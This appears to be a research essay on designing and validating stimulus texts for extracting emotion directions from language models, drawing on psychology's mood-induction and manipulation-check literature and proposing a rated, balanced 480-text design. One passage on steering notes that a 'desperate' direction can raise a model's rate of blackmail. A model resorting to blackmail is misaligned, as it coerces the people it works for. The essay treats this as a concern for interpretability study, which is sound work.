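Much of this also applies to texts that a model reads, especially Clark's argument. A model produces essentially the same activations each time it reads the same story, so a study of one model is like an experiment with a single, perfectly consistent participant. Nearly all the random error in a direction therefore comes from the choice of texts.

The norms are harder to apply to sentences, because most of them are ratings of isolated words. A lexicon gives "afraid" the same rating in "she was afraid" and "she was never afraid again". *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) still uses such ratings for emotion words in context, training a probe to predict a word's lexicon valence and arousal from the activation at that word. The probe may learn the word's usual meaning instead of its meaning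 in the sentence.

Studies of story directions usually have a similar gap. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, compares its vectors with ratings of 45 emotion words that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Because people rated words such as "desperate" and not the stories in the corpus, the ratings don't show whether the desperate stories are as arousing as the word suggests, or more arousing than the angry ones.

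In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), scores for 44,728 isolated words correlated with the NRC ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The researchers suggest that arousal depends on a situation that single words can't provide. The direction or the model is a more likely cause, because Mohammad's raters saw the same words without any situation and agreed almost perfectly on their arousal.

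Norms also exist for whole texts. Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Text (ANET) provides ratings of short descriptions of situations on the same dimensions as ANEW. Keeman cites a validated set of emotional vignettes for which more than 80% of readers identified the intended emotion. Such sets are small by the standards of interpretability research, and their ratings don't cover stories newly generated by a model.

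In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) used three collections of sentences that people had rated for valence: EmoBank, which mixes letters, news, blogs and fiction; Facebook posts; and literary texts, including Hemingway, Plath and nineteenth-century Danish hymns. From each collection, they selected the sentences rated at least one standard deviation above or below the average, then computed the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings in a sentence encoder.

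Each direction predicted the ratings in the other two collections almost as well as in its own, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.70. On Facebook posts, a direction from the literary texts reached 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the posts' own direction. This is good evidence against confounds peculiar to one collection, such as the religious vocabulary of the hymns. All three collections could still share confounds, because the researchers selected sentences by valence without matching them for arousal, length or topic.

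For arousal, the correlation was 0.65 on Facebook posts and 0.36 on EmoBank. Raters agreed much less about arousal in EmoBank (0.25, against 0.82 for the posts, where 1 is perfect agreement). Inconsistent ratings can't fully explain the lower correlation, because EmoBank's valence ratings were nearly as inconsistent and the valence direction did well there. Without the agreement figures, a reader might have attributed the weaker EmoBank result to the encoder alone.

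Lyngbaek and colleagues also found that neutral, negative and positive sentences formed a triangle, with the neutral ones off the line between the other two. A direction from neutral to positive text therefore includes whatever separates neutral writing from emotional writing in general. Subtracting neutral texts can add a confound that subtracting texts of the opposite valence would avoid.

Rating a whole story corpus this way would be expensive. With 20 ratings per story, Anthropic's 205,200 stories would need 4.1 million ratings for arousal alone, almost four times what Warriner and colleagues collected for all three dimensions. But comparing the average arousal of two emotions doesn't require rating every story. Collecting ten ratings for each of 20 stories per emotion would take 34,200 ratings, about a tenth as many as Warriner and colleagues used for their arousal norms.

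The raters would also need a more specific question than the ones used for words. Someone reading about a terrified character may feel amused, or bored after many similar stories. Asking how the reader feels would therefore give different norms from asking how the character feels, and two sets of stories that match on one can differ widely on the other. Emotion directions from stories are supposed to represent what the text expresses, so the character's arousal is usually the one to match.

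## Mood induction and the dispute over manipulation checks

Many psychologists use texts to put readers in a mood so that they can study how the mood affects memory or judgment. They usually ask participants how they feel to find out whether the mood changed. This is a manipulation check, a measurement of whether a manipulation changed what it was meant to change. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much such checks prove, and much of the argument has been about short written sentences.

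### Velten's sentences

In *A laboratory task for induction of mood states*, Velten (1968) had participants read sixty sentences and try to feel the mood they suggested. The elation group read sentences such as "This is great—I really do feel good—I am elated about things". The depression group read sentences such as "I have too many bad things in my life", and a control group read neutral ones such as "Utah is the Beehive State". Velten then took seven measures, including reported mood, writing speed and decision time. The elation and depression groups differed significantly on five of them. Because the procedure is cheap and easy to standardize, it became one of the most common ways to induce a mood.

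The instructions in Velten's procedure make clear what the experimenter wants. In the version Walsh (1986) used in *Cognitive Processes as Mediators of Emotion*, participants read that the purpose is to see "whether a person can talk themselves into a mood". When they then get a mood questionnaire, they know which answers the experimenter is hoping for. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Critics of the procedure argued that participants might be reporting the mood the experimenter wanted without feeling it.

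### Experiments on demand

Velten had anticipated the objection, so he showed other participants five sample sentences and asked them to behave as they thought people would after reading all sixty. Those simulating elation and those simulating depression did not differ significantly, so apparently people couldn't produce the real results by guessing. But the simulators had seen only five sentences, and Perrig and Perrig (1988), in *Mood and memory*, point out that estimating how others behave is a different task from acting elated oneself.

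In 1981, Buchwald, Strack and Coyne made a fairer comparison by giving the simulators a summary of the sentences, stressing the instruction to simulate, and asking for honest answers afterward. This time, the simulators performed the tasks no differently from people who had gone through the real induction, so pretending could reproduce results that had seemed to require a mood.

Polivy and Doyle (1980) reversed the demand by telling some participants that people who read the sentences tend to feel the opposite of what the sentences express. If participants only report what the experimenter expects, the depressing sentences should then make them report feeling better. If the sentences alone determine reported mood, the false information should make no difference. These participants reported no change in mood, which fit neither prediction. Under the normal instructions, the elation and depression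 groups differed in reported depression, anxiety and hostility. Two groups who only acted elated or depressed also differed, usually by more.

If the sentences shift reported mood by *s*, demand shifts it by *d*, and the two effects add up, then the normal procedure gives *s* + *d* and the reversed condition gives *s* − *d*. If the reversed shift is about zero, *s* and *d* are about equal, and each supplies about half of the normal effect. This is only a rough estimate, since participants may not have fully believed the false information. But it agrees with Polivy and Doyle's conclusion, as Walsh summarizes it, that demand contributes to the reported moods but doesn't entirely explain them. However, their elation and depression groups did not differ significantly on four behavioral tasks.

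The procedure's defenders replied that people who can fake a mood on request don't necessarily do so when nobody asks, as Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues (2019) report in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*. David Clark (1983), in *On the induction of depressed mood in the laboratory*, added that the depression sentences mimic many effects of natural depression, some of which would be hard to fake. He also reports that 30% to 50% of participants don't respond to the sentences, which is mild evidence against the demand explanation because these participants evidently don't give the answer the experimenter wants.

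*In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure* (Finegan and Seligman, 1995) reports a placebo test in which participants received the neutral sentences with an instruction to feel either good or bad. The two placebo groups did not differ from each other or from an ordinary neutral group, while the real mood sentences did produce differences. This is good evidence that an instruction to feel something isn't enough by itself. The placebo doesn't remove the demand that comes from the sentences, since readers can infer the expected answer from "I am elated" but not from a fact about Utah.

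Other results suggest that instructions can be enough to change reported mood. Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues showed 445 people a film clip online, then played them music. During the music, some read Velten sentences and others closed their eyes and tried to enter the mood. Compared with neutral conditions, the positive versions raised reported happiness by 1.35 standard deviations, and the negative versions raised reported sadness by 1.28. The sentences had no detectable advantage over the closed-eyes instruction. The clips and music may have caused most of the change in both groups. People with their eyes closed could also think of something emotional, while Finegan and Seligman's placebo groups had to read trivia.

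Walsh tested whether the sentences have to be believable. If they work by making readers think that their lives are going well or badly, believable sentences should work better. After 62 students had rated Velten's sentences, Walsh gave 85 others the 20 most believable or 20 least believable sentences from the elation or depression set, or 20 neutral ones. The table shows how their scores changed on two scales of a mood questionnaire, with positive numbers indicating a better mood:

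| Sentences | Vigor | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Elation, believable | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Elation, unbelievable | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Depression, believable | −5.9 | −6.5 |
| Depression, unbelievable | −5.7 | −4.3 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 3.5 |

Believability made no significant difference, and neither writing speed nor symbol copying differed between the groups. Walsh considers this consistent with the demand explanation. But with 17 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, and 20 sentences may be too few to slow anyone's handwriting. The neutral group also started out much more depressed than the others, so its improvement may be a return to normal. Still, sentences that readers found hard to believe passed the self-report check about as well as the believable ones.

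### The size of the effects

Westermann, Spies and colleagues (1996), in *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures*, combined 250 effects from 11 procedures, including Velten's. Films and stories worked best, especially when participants were told to enter the mood. For elation, all other procedures were considerably weaker. For negative moods, Velten's sentences, music, imagination and a few other procedures worked about as well as films or stories presented without that instruction.

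Effects were smaller when researchers controlled for demand or hid the purpose of the experiment, and smaller for behavior than for self-reports. But the effects on behavior did not disappear, so Westermann and colleagues conclude that demand can explain only part of the effects. Polivy and Doyle reached a similar conclusion from far less data.

*The Manipulation of Affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined 874 samples totalling 53,509 participants and found that mood induction had an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. If two groups differed by that much, the average person in the induced group would score above about 91% of the comparison group. *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness* (Mageras, McGinn and Quigley, 2026) reports that the average in that analysis was 1.59 for negative moods and 0.91 for positive ones, and below 0.50 for jokes or for music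 without instructions to feel anything. In the 2026 paper's own online experiment, film clips raised happiness by only 0.43, and many viewers reported no increase.

Publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often, probably distorts these averages less than it distorts findings about what moods do. With 15 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. A true effect of 1.32 will pass that threshold more than nine times out of ten, so few studies would go unpublished. A true effect of 0.4 will pass less than one time in five, and the results that pass will be nearly double the true effect or more. Effects on behavior are smaller than effects on reported mood, so publication bias inflates them more. These calculations omit another kind of selection, because an experimenter whose induction fails its manipulation check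 may never run or publish the main study.

### An emotion concept without the mood

Besides real moods and compliance, priming is a third possible explanation for the effects of Velten's sentences. Reading sixty sentences about failure brings to mind the concept of depression and what the reader knows about it, which could change how they remember or judge things without making them sad. This could happen even if participants answer honestly.

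Perrig and Perrig tested this on memory. Earlier experiments had found that people in an induced mood learn words that match the mood more easily. Without inducing a mood, the Perrigs asked 26 students to behave as if they were extremely happy or extremely sad while learning 75 pleasant ("sunshine"), unpleasant ("funeral") and neutral ("desk") nouns. Students who acted sad later recalled an average of 8.0 unpleasant words and 6.5 pleasant ones. Those who acted happy recalled 7.2 pleasant words and 6.1 unpleasant ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

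A second experiment with 40 students gave a much clearer result. Those who acted happy during both learning and recall remembered an average of 10.2 pleasant words and 5.7 unpleasant ones, while those who acted sad throughout remembered 4.9 pleasant and 9.5 unpleasant. When students switched roles before recall, the pattern disappeared. The Perrigs conclude that a mood may be sufficient for the memory effect but isn't necessary, because knowledge about moods can produce it too.

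In the first experiment, only six of the 26 students said that acting had changed their mood, and the effect did not depend on those six. The 14 students who mentioned the hypothesis afterward showed the effect and the other 12 did not, which looks like demand. The Perrigs disagree, partly because a third of the words that students recalled clashed with the mood they were acting, and only one student admitted to leaving any words out. But a student trying to confirm the hypothesis could have studied the matching words harder and still reported every word they remembered, so the data don't distinguish demand from the use of knowledge about moods.

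Two other findings favor the view that inductions produce a real mood. Snyder and White (1982) asked people how much time they had spent on pleasant and unpleasant activities in the past week. People reported more pleasant activities after an elation induction and more unpleasant ones after a depression induction. Participants who only expected an induction showed no such difference, although expecting to become depressed presumably brings depression to mind. In another of their experiments, people who expected mood sentences but received neutral ones showed no difference either.

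The other finding, from Sherwood and colleagues (1981), is that sentences about the reader induce moods better than sentences that aren't. "She has too many bad things in her life" should prime the concept of depression about as well as the first-person version, so priming alone doesn't predict the gap. Demand might predict it, because a sentence about someone else gives less of a hint about how the reader ought to feel.

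No single experiment rules out all the alternatives. Researchers can use a simulation group to see which effects people can produce without the mood, and a placebo group to see which effects expectation can produce without the sentences. The Perrigs recommend adding people who are clinically depressed, because the experiment didn't cause their mood. If an effect appears in patients and in induced participants but not in simulators, knowledge about moods is a poor explanation for it.

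### Are manipulation checks worth having?

As a simpler safeguard, most experimenters ask participants a question or two about their mood. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that such a question can act as a second manipulation as well as a measurement. Asking people whether they feel angry may make them notice the anger, wonder where it came from, or work out what the study is about. The question can therefore strengthen, weaken or interact with the effect of the first manipulation. Hauser et al. recommend testing the manipulation on separate participants beforehand, or using behavioral and other nonverbal measures.

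Ejelöv and Luke (2020) are more favorable to checks, as the title of their review, *"Rarely Safe to Assume"*, suggests. Without any check, a null result is hard to interpret, because the manipulation may have failed to induce the mood, or the mood may have had no effect on the outcome. A pilot test can distinguish these explanations only if the manipulation works the same way in the main study, and Clark's nonresponders give reason to doubt that it will work equally well on every sample.

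Nonverbal measures also have limits. Siegel et al. (2018) combined 202 studies that induced emotions in the laboratory and recorded heart, skin and other bodily responses. Most of the measures rose, but the pattern did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Researchers can therefore use a faster heart rate to check that a film had some effect, but not to tell whether it caused fear or anger.

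In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko (2021) coded 348 manipulations from one year of a leading journal. Researchers had invented most of them for the study at hand. About two fifths had no support beyond looking plausible, and most of the checks were a single self-report question. Chester and Lasko recommend validating manipulations before use and estimating their effects on both their target and things they are not supposed to change.

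Hauser and colleagues and the defenders of manipulation checks disagree largely about when and how to run them. Running the check on a separate sample keeps it from interfering with the main experiment, and the check can then be as long as the experimenter likes. Chester and Lasko's last recommendation concerns a different problem, which better timing would not solve.

### Checking that nothing else changed

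An ordinary manipulation check tests whether the target changed, while a discriminant check tests whether anything else did. In the earlier forest example, readers could find fear in every fear text and in none of the others, so the texts would pass the ordinary check perfectly. The resulting direction would still align more closely with forests than with fear. The ordinary check confirms that the concept part *c* is present but doesn't measure the topic imbalance, *p*₁ − *p*₀, which a discriminant check does.

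Velten's sentences do badly on such checks. In Walsh's experiment, the depression sentences lowered vigor and increased fatigue and confusion as well as depression. If people then perform worse on a memory test, the cause could be tiredness. Riskind and Rholes (1983), in *Somatic Versus Self-Devaluative Statements in the Velten Mood Induction Procedure*, addressed a claim by Frost, Graf and Becker that the sentences suggesting bodily symptoms of depression lower mood and the self-critical ones do not. If that claim is true, researchers can't use the whole set to show that self-criticism causes depression. Asking participants whether they feel depressed can't test the claim, because their answers don't show which sentences lowered their mood.

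The neutral sentences add another confound. Facts such as "Utah is the Beehive State" differ from the mood sentences in valence, but also in not being about the reader. To address this, Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues wrote neutral sentences in the first person, such as "I feel pretty neutral today". On a nine-point scale from unhappy to happy, people rated these at 5.4 on average and the neutral facts at 5.7, compared with 6.8 for the positive sentences and 3.2 for the negative ones. In the main experiment, the two kinds of neutral sentence did not differ significantly in their effect on reported mood, but they could still differ in their effect on other outcomes. For example, thinking about oneself may make the mind wander, which would affect a test of attention.

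A discriminant check can't require that nothing else changes. Joseph and colleagues found that inducing positive emotions reduces negative ones, and vice versa. Making people sad will also make them less happy, and it would make no sense to call that a confound. As with arousal and fear earlier, the experimenter has to decide in advance which changes belong to the target. Mageras and colleagues had viewers rate sadness, anxiety and calm along with happiness, which can show whether a clip raised happiness specifically or just made people calmer.

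A researcher can also easily pass a discriminant check by collecting too little data. Suppose they compare the arousal of 20 desperate stories with that of 20 calm-sounding comparison stories and find no significant difference. The 95% interval extends about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction, so the groups could still differ considerably. With 200 stories per group, it extends only about 0.2. Reporting the interval is therefore much more informative than reporting only that the groups did not differ significantly.

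### What readers infer about unmentioned facts

A text can also change what readers believe about things it doesn't mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Political scientists often describe a fictional country to survey respondents, call it a democracy in only one of two versions, and ask whether they would support attacking it. Even if the versions differ by only a few words, respondents who read that the country is a democracy also form different beliefs about where it is, and those beliefs can affect their support for an attack.

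Dafoe and colleagues call two versions information equivalent if they lead to the same beliefs about everything except the attribute under study. The problem has a simple form. Let *D* be the change in the belief that the country is a democracy, *B* the change in the belief that it is, say, an ally, and let *β* and *γ* be the effects of these beliefs on support for an attack. The experiment measures

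total effect = *βD* + *γB*

Suppose *β* is −0.10 and *γ* is −0.30, and the word "democracy" raises the first belief by 0.8 and the second by 0.3. The total effect is −0.08 − 0.09 = −0.17, and more than half of it comes from the second belief, which isn't about democracy. Asking respondents whether the country is a democracy would measure only *D*.

Dafoe and colleagues detect the problem with placebo tests, which ask respondents about background facts that should be the same in both versions, such as the country's location. If the answers differ between versions, the versions are not information equivalent. They also tried three remedies. Encouraging respondents in general terms to keep the background the same did not work. Explicitly stating a detail balanced beliefs about that detail and closely related ones, but not about the rest. The third remedy was to write a natural experiment into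 the scenario, so that something close to chance determines whether the country becomes a democracy. This can balance all the background beliefs at once, but it makes the scenario more unusual and creates other problems.

Anthropic's list of 100 topics is much like the second remedy. Fixing the topic put the grandmother's ring in every version of the pawn shop story, but the bounced check still appeared only in the desperate one. The instruction to make the stories diverse resembles the first remedy, since it told the writer to avoid a pattern without controlling any particular detail. Under the third remedy, each story might describe a job applicant with the same age, savings and family waiting for a letter, and only the letter's contents, an offer or a rejection, would vary.

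Placebo questions would be easy to write for stories. Readers could judge the character's wealth, the character's age, or the time of day, even when the story doesn't mention them. If the answers differ between the desperate stories and the rest, a "desperate" direction may include those differences. This applies even to texts that match almost word for word. In Anthropic's Tylenol test, only the dose changed, but a model reading about 8,000 mg may represent the user as careless or suicidal as well as in danger. A word count or a baseline of static word vectors would miss such inferences because they aren't in the text. Putting the questions to the model that supplies the activations would at least show which inferences it can report.

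### When a model checks its own stories

Suppose a researcher has a language model write a story about desperation, then asks the same model which emotion the story expresses, and it answers "desperation". This check has some of the weakness of asking Velten's readers how they feel, because those readers learned the expected answer from the sentences and instructions. The model's answer comes from the same associations that shaped the story. If it associates desperation with unpaid bills, a story about unpaid bills will pass whether or not it conveys much desperation. Using a different model as the judge helps to the extent that its associations differ, but models trained on overlapping text may share many of them.

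Human readers are more independent. People read the samples of 300 stories in Anthropic's study and in Hollowell's, but a reader who knows the intended emotion still has a strong hint. Hiding the label and having the reader choose from a list would remove that hint. But confusing near-synonyms such as "mad" and "irate" would not mean that the story had failed.

Extracting a direction for fear differs from Velten's mood induction because it requires only that the texts express fear. No writer, reader or model has to be afraid. Velten's critics said that his sentences might bring the concept of depression to mind without making anyone depressed. That would have been a failure for Velten, but it is enough for extracting a concept direction. Compliance is also welcome here. Participants who report a mood to please the experimenter give false data, but a model that writes a frightening story because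 the prompt asked for one has produced a usable stimulus.

The argument of Hauser and colleagues mostly doesn't apply here either. Researchers can record a model's activations in one run and ask it about the text in another, so the question can't affect the recorded activations. They therefore have little reason not to ask dozens of questions about each story, most of them about properties other than the emotion.

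The distinction between concept and state also matters when researchers steer a model. The Perrigs' students changed what they remembered by acting happy or sad, and most of them reported no change in mood. A "desperate" direction that raises the rate of blackmail could likewise work by making the model's output fit what it has learned about desperate people. The higher rate would show that the direction affects behavior and would be a reason for concern whatever the explanation, but it would not be evidence that the model is in a state of desperation. Asking the steered model how it feels wouldn't provide that evidence, because a direction that makes words about desperation more likely will also affect the answer.

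## A proposed standard for interpretability stimulus sets

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched 25 open models for a direction that represents pain specifically, rather than anything unpleasant. Their main stimulus set has 100 sentences about pain and 100 comparison sentences about fear, anger and disgust, things going badly, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They wrote one version from a rigid template and another in freer language. The set is one of the more careful ones in interpretability, but the resulting pain direction depends heavily on which comparison sentences the researchers subtract. The table compares it with six other studies.

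| Study | What was balanced | Who checked what | Confound found or suspected | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 100 topics across all emotions | The researchers read 300 stories | Invented events, stock gestures, perhaps length | Prompts and 60 samples |
| Hollowell | The same 100 topics | The author read 300 stories | Word choice, which explains part of the valence result | Code and data |
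| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Number of stories per emotion and writer | The researchers left content analysis for later | Writer, perhaps through length | Code and stories |
| Keeman | Characters, setting and length within pairs | The author and three software tools | Remaining vocabulary | Texts and item details |
| Xenos and colleagues | Set size, with topic skewed on purpose | 23 people rated steered outputs | Topic | Promised after acceptance |
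| von Klinski and colleagues | Questions, and prompts in a second version | A language model and the first author | Obedience and likelihood in earlier probes | Texts and code |
| Tagliabue and colleagues | Number of sentences per category; verbs and length in the template version | The authors, using static word vectors | Choice of comparison texts; injury | Sentences and code |

Most of these confounds involve something the researchers had not balanced, such as the events within Anthropic's topics. None of the studies appears to have asked readers who didn't know the labels to rate the texts used for extraction. Xenos and colleagues recruited raters to score 296 steered responses, and the raters ranked five methods in the same order as the language model judge. That supports their steering scores, but it doesn't show what was in the training texts.

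The researchers differed in how directly they could measure a confound. Xenos and colleagues knew the size of the topic imbalance because they had created it, and von Klinski and colleagues wrote tests in which truth conflicts with obedience. The others mostly had to infer a confound from its effects.

### The steps in order

A standard based on these cases could have nine steps. The words in parentheses show whether each step rests on evidence from experiments with models or on judgment.

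1. Name the claim and its rivals (judgment). Before generating any text, researchers write down what the direction is supposed to show and what else could produce the same result. If the claim is that fear makes a model refuse risky tasks, the rivals include arousal, unpleasantness and words about danger. They should set the pass marks for later checks at the same time. Hollowell's directions identified none of 12 emotional scenarios under his strict test. After he corrected for each direction's baseline, the right emotion was among the top 15 for all 12. He had chosen that correction after seeing the failure, so he reported the result as a clue rather than a finding.

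2. Cross the target with topic, format and writer (evidence for topic and writer, mostly judgment for format). Each emotion should appear equally often with each topic, in each format and from each writer. A planted topic imbalance nearly halved a steering score, and arousal correlations changed with the writer. The evidence on format comes mainly from lie detection. Jeong used only third-person passages to compare models, because role-play and first-person generation can shift a direction. That removes the confound but can't show whether the direction works in other formats.

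3. Fix length before pooling (some evidence). Researchers can choose a narrow range, such as 140 to 160 tokens, and generate extra texts to replace those outside it. Length alone predicts the label in several existing datasets. How much it tilts a pooled emotion direction in a chat model is still unknown.

4. Have people who don't know the labels rate the texts (judgment). They rate the target concept, neighboring concepts, valence and arousal. This is routine in psychology, but nobody seems to have tested whether a rated set gives a better concept direction than an unrated one.

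5. Run simple baselines (evidence). Researchers try to predict the labels from length, from topic and from averaged static word vectors. On the pain sentences, as *World Properties without World Models* reports, a keyword baseline reached an AUC of 0.73 and static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. Tagliabue and colleagues also looked for results that static vectors couldn't reproduce. In the language models, the directions from the template and the freer sentences had an average cosine of 0.61. In static vectors it was between 0.14 and 0.30.

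6. Plant a known confound (evidence). Researchers extract a second direction from a deliberately unbalanced version of the set and see whether their checks catch the confound. Several lie probes looked good until von Klinski and colleagues tested them on cases where the true answer disobeyed an instruction.

7. Report results under more than one comparison set (evidence). Tagliabue and colleagues first subtracted all the comparison sentences from the pain sentences, but only neutral sentences from the fear sentences. The two directions had a cosine of 0.12. When they used neutral sentences for both, it rose to 0.58, and the cosine between pain and negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77. Static word vectors show the same pattern, so the low cosines are poor evidence of how a language model separates pain from fear.

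8. Test on human-written text (evidence). One of Anthropic's emotion probes did well on synthetic dialogues and then failed on natural documents. Hollowell found that each of his 171 directions was more active on its own stories than on natural text, by a median of 2.1 standard deviations. But he had extracted the directions from those stories, so some gap was expected. Labeled texts by human writers make a harder test.

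9. Release the texts and ratings (judgment). Barenholtz could run static vectors on the original pain sentences, which were public, but not on Anthropic's stories.

### A design with 480 texts

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for fear. They choose four emotions that cover the combinations of valence and arousal: calm (pleasant, low arousal), sad (unpleasant, low), excited (pleasant, high) and afraid (unpleasant, high). They cross these with 20 topics, three formats (a third-person story, a first-person email and an interview) and two writer models. One text for each combination gives 4 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 480 texts, or 120 per emotion.

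The four emotions allow several subtractions. Suppose each activation contains one unit of valence (positive or negative), one unit of arousal (positive or negative) and one unit specific to its emotion, all at right angles. The resulting fear directions have these cosines:

| Subtraction | With unpleasantness | With arousal | With the part specific to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid minus the average of the other three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
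| Afraid minus excited | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Afraid minus sad | 0 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Afraid minus excited minus sad plus calm | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last subtraction cancels both valence and arousal, provided that their effects are additive. If steering with this direction still makes the model refuse risky tasks, neither valence nor arousal explains the refusals. But the direction also subtracts the parts specific to excitement and sadness and adds the part specific to calm, so its cosine with the part specific to fear is only 0.50. Replacing each of excited, sad and calm with an average of three emotions would raise the cosine to 0.71, but would require another 720 texts.

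#### The rating load

Ten people rate how strongly each text expresses each of the four emotions. Ten others rate the character's valence and arousal, so that judging a text as "afraid" doesn't influence the arousal rating. All six scales run from 1 to 9. Each of the 480 texts gets ten ratings on each scale, for a total of 28,800 ratings.

If each person reads 40 texts, the study needs 240 people. At 30 seconds to read a text and five seconds per rating, each person works for half an hour, for a total of 120 hours. At $15 an hour, the study costs $1,800 before platform fees.

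#### Estimating the imbalances

The researcher also records other properties of each text, such as its length or whether it mentions money or bodily symptoms. A regression then estimates how much each property *z* differs between emotions:

*z* = *a* + *b*₁ × sad + *b*₂ × excited + *b*₃ × afraid + topic + format + writer + error

Here "sad" is 1 for sad texts and 0 for all others, and likewise for the other two. Calm is the baseline. The imbalance between the afraid texts and the average of the other three emotions is

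*b*₃ − (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/3

This quantity multiplies a confound's effect in the difference of means. In a fully crossed set, it equals the plain difference between the averages. The topic, format and writer terms make the estimate more precise by removing variation unrelated to emotion.

The six texts that share a topic and an emotion are not independent, so the researcher has to account for their correlation. If that correlation is 0.2 after the regression has removed just over a third of the variance, the 95% interval for the imbalance extends about 0.23 standard deviations in each direction, measured by the property's standard deviation within an emotion. Halving the width of that interval would take 80 topics.

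A reasonable rule has three outcomes:

- If the whole interval lies within half a standard deviation of zero, accept the set for that property.
- If the estimate itself is more than half a standard deviation from zero, rewrite some texts.
- Otherwise, add topics until the interval is narrow enough to decide.

The margin of half a standard deviation is a judgment call. If one standard deviation of the property affects activations as much as the concept does, an imbalance of half a standard deviation lowers the cosine similarity between the extracted direction and the concept direction to 0.89. A property with a stronger effect needs a tighter margin.

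For example, suppose bodily symptoms such as sweating appear in 70% of the afraid texts, 30% of the excited, 20% of the sad and 10% of the calm. The rate in the afraid texts is 50 percentage points above the average of the other three groups, or about 1.2 standard deviations. Removing the symptoms from 48 of the 120 afraid texts lowers the gap to 10 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, which just passes.

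Valence and arousal need a different test because they are supposed to vary in this design. The afraid texts should match the excited ones on arousal and the sad ones on valence. For the last subtraction in the table, the researcher applies the same formula to the average ratings, afraid minus excited minus sad plus calm. The result should be close to zero on both scales.

#### Rewriting or dropping a text

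A text fails if its average rating for the intended emotion is below 6, or less than two points above its average rating for any other emotion. The researcher collects ten more ratings for a failed text and rewrites it if it fails again. Different people then rate the rewritten text, to avoid the selection effect that arises with noisy word norms.

If the rewritten text also fails, the researcher drops it together with the three texts that share its topic, format and writer, because dropping it alone would unbalance the set. If 5% of texts failed and the researcher rewrote none of them, dropping whole groups would remove about 22 of the 120 groups, or 89 texts. If rewriting fixed four out of five failures, the loss would fall to about 19 texts.

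Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar rule and kept a question only if the answers from all three of their models passed. They stopped looking for new questions about a character once they had 100, or after ten rounds without improvement. A project like this one also needs such a limit, or the researcher may keep rewriting until the ratings look good by chance.

#### Testing the checks

Next, the researcher trains a baseline classifier on averaged static word vectors from 16 topics and tests it on the other four, where chance accuracy is 25%. They can also extract the directions from one writer's texts and test them on the other's.

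A researcher can plant a topic imbalance using only the existing texts. If five of the 20 topics involve illness, they supply 30 of the 120 texts for each emotion, or 25%. The researcher extracts a fear direction from 27 afraid texts about illness and three about other topics, leaving the texts for the other emotions unchanged. Illness then accounts for 90% of the afraid texts, 65 percentage points more than for the other emotions. For comparison, the researcher extracts a second fear direction from 30 afraid texts with the normal mix of topics.

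A second test should add something only to the afraid texts, such as a sentence about a radio playing in the next room, because contrastive covariance steering would probably miss it.

GoEmotions has human-written texts labeled for fear, sadness and excitement, but none labeled for calm. The calm texts would have to come from another source or from a small set that people write for the purpose.

### Cost

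The ratings cost far more than the texts. A benchmark such as AXBENCH generates examples for a fraction of a cent each, while paying 20 people to rate one text here costs almost $4. Covering all 171 of Anthropic's emotions with the same design would require 20,520 texts. Asking raters about every emotion for every text would be impractical, and even with four emotion scales per text, the ratings would take about 5,130 hours and cost $77,000.

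A large project could have people rate a random sample of each emotion's stories and use a language model to rate the rest. The human ratings would show whether the model's errors differ between emotions. If the model overrates arousal by half a point in every story, the error cancels out when emotions are compared, but overrating it only in stories about fear creates a false imbalance or hides a real one.

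The baselines, the planted test and the alternative subtractions need no raters and little compute, so a student with no budget can run all of them.

### Controls that remove part of the concept

A more serious objection is that balancing a stimulus set can remove the concept the researcher wanted to study. Whether a feature is a confound depends on the claim, as with arousal and fear. This standard therefore requires controls only for the listed rival explanations. If nobody would explain the result by bodily symptoms, the researcher doesn't need to remove them from the stimuli.

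In the pain study, for example, Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences about injuries that explicitly cause no pain. In every model, these sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls, so the direction responds somewhat to injury. Adding them to the comparison texts and subtracting them might have removed part of the concept of physical pain, which usually comes with an injury. They instead reported injury as a minor confound, which seems the better choice when the boundary between concept and confound is unclear.

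Adding comparison concepts also seems to stop helping eventually. Xenos and colleagues varied how many other concepts their method uses to identify confounds. Five to ten gave most of the benefit, and performance peaked at 20 and declined at 50. They suggest that a large pool brings in noise or concepts that overlap with the target. They chose the concepts at random from a varied benchmark, so a pool of near-synonyms for fear could hurt performance at a much smaller size.

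To help detect overcontrol, raters could also judge how typical each text is of its emotion, which would add 4,800 ratings and about $100. If rewriting makes the afraid texts less typical, the researcher should keep both versions and report the directions from each.

### Directions that steer well anyway

Researchers who only want to change a model's output can reasonably ask why it matters if a direction for cheerfulness also contains sunshine. For that purpose, rating the outputs makes more sense than rating the stimulus set. In the human study by Xenos and colleagues, their method scored 1.01 out of 2 and the next best scored 0.50, which is strong evidence that it steers better on that benchmark.

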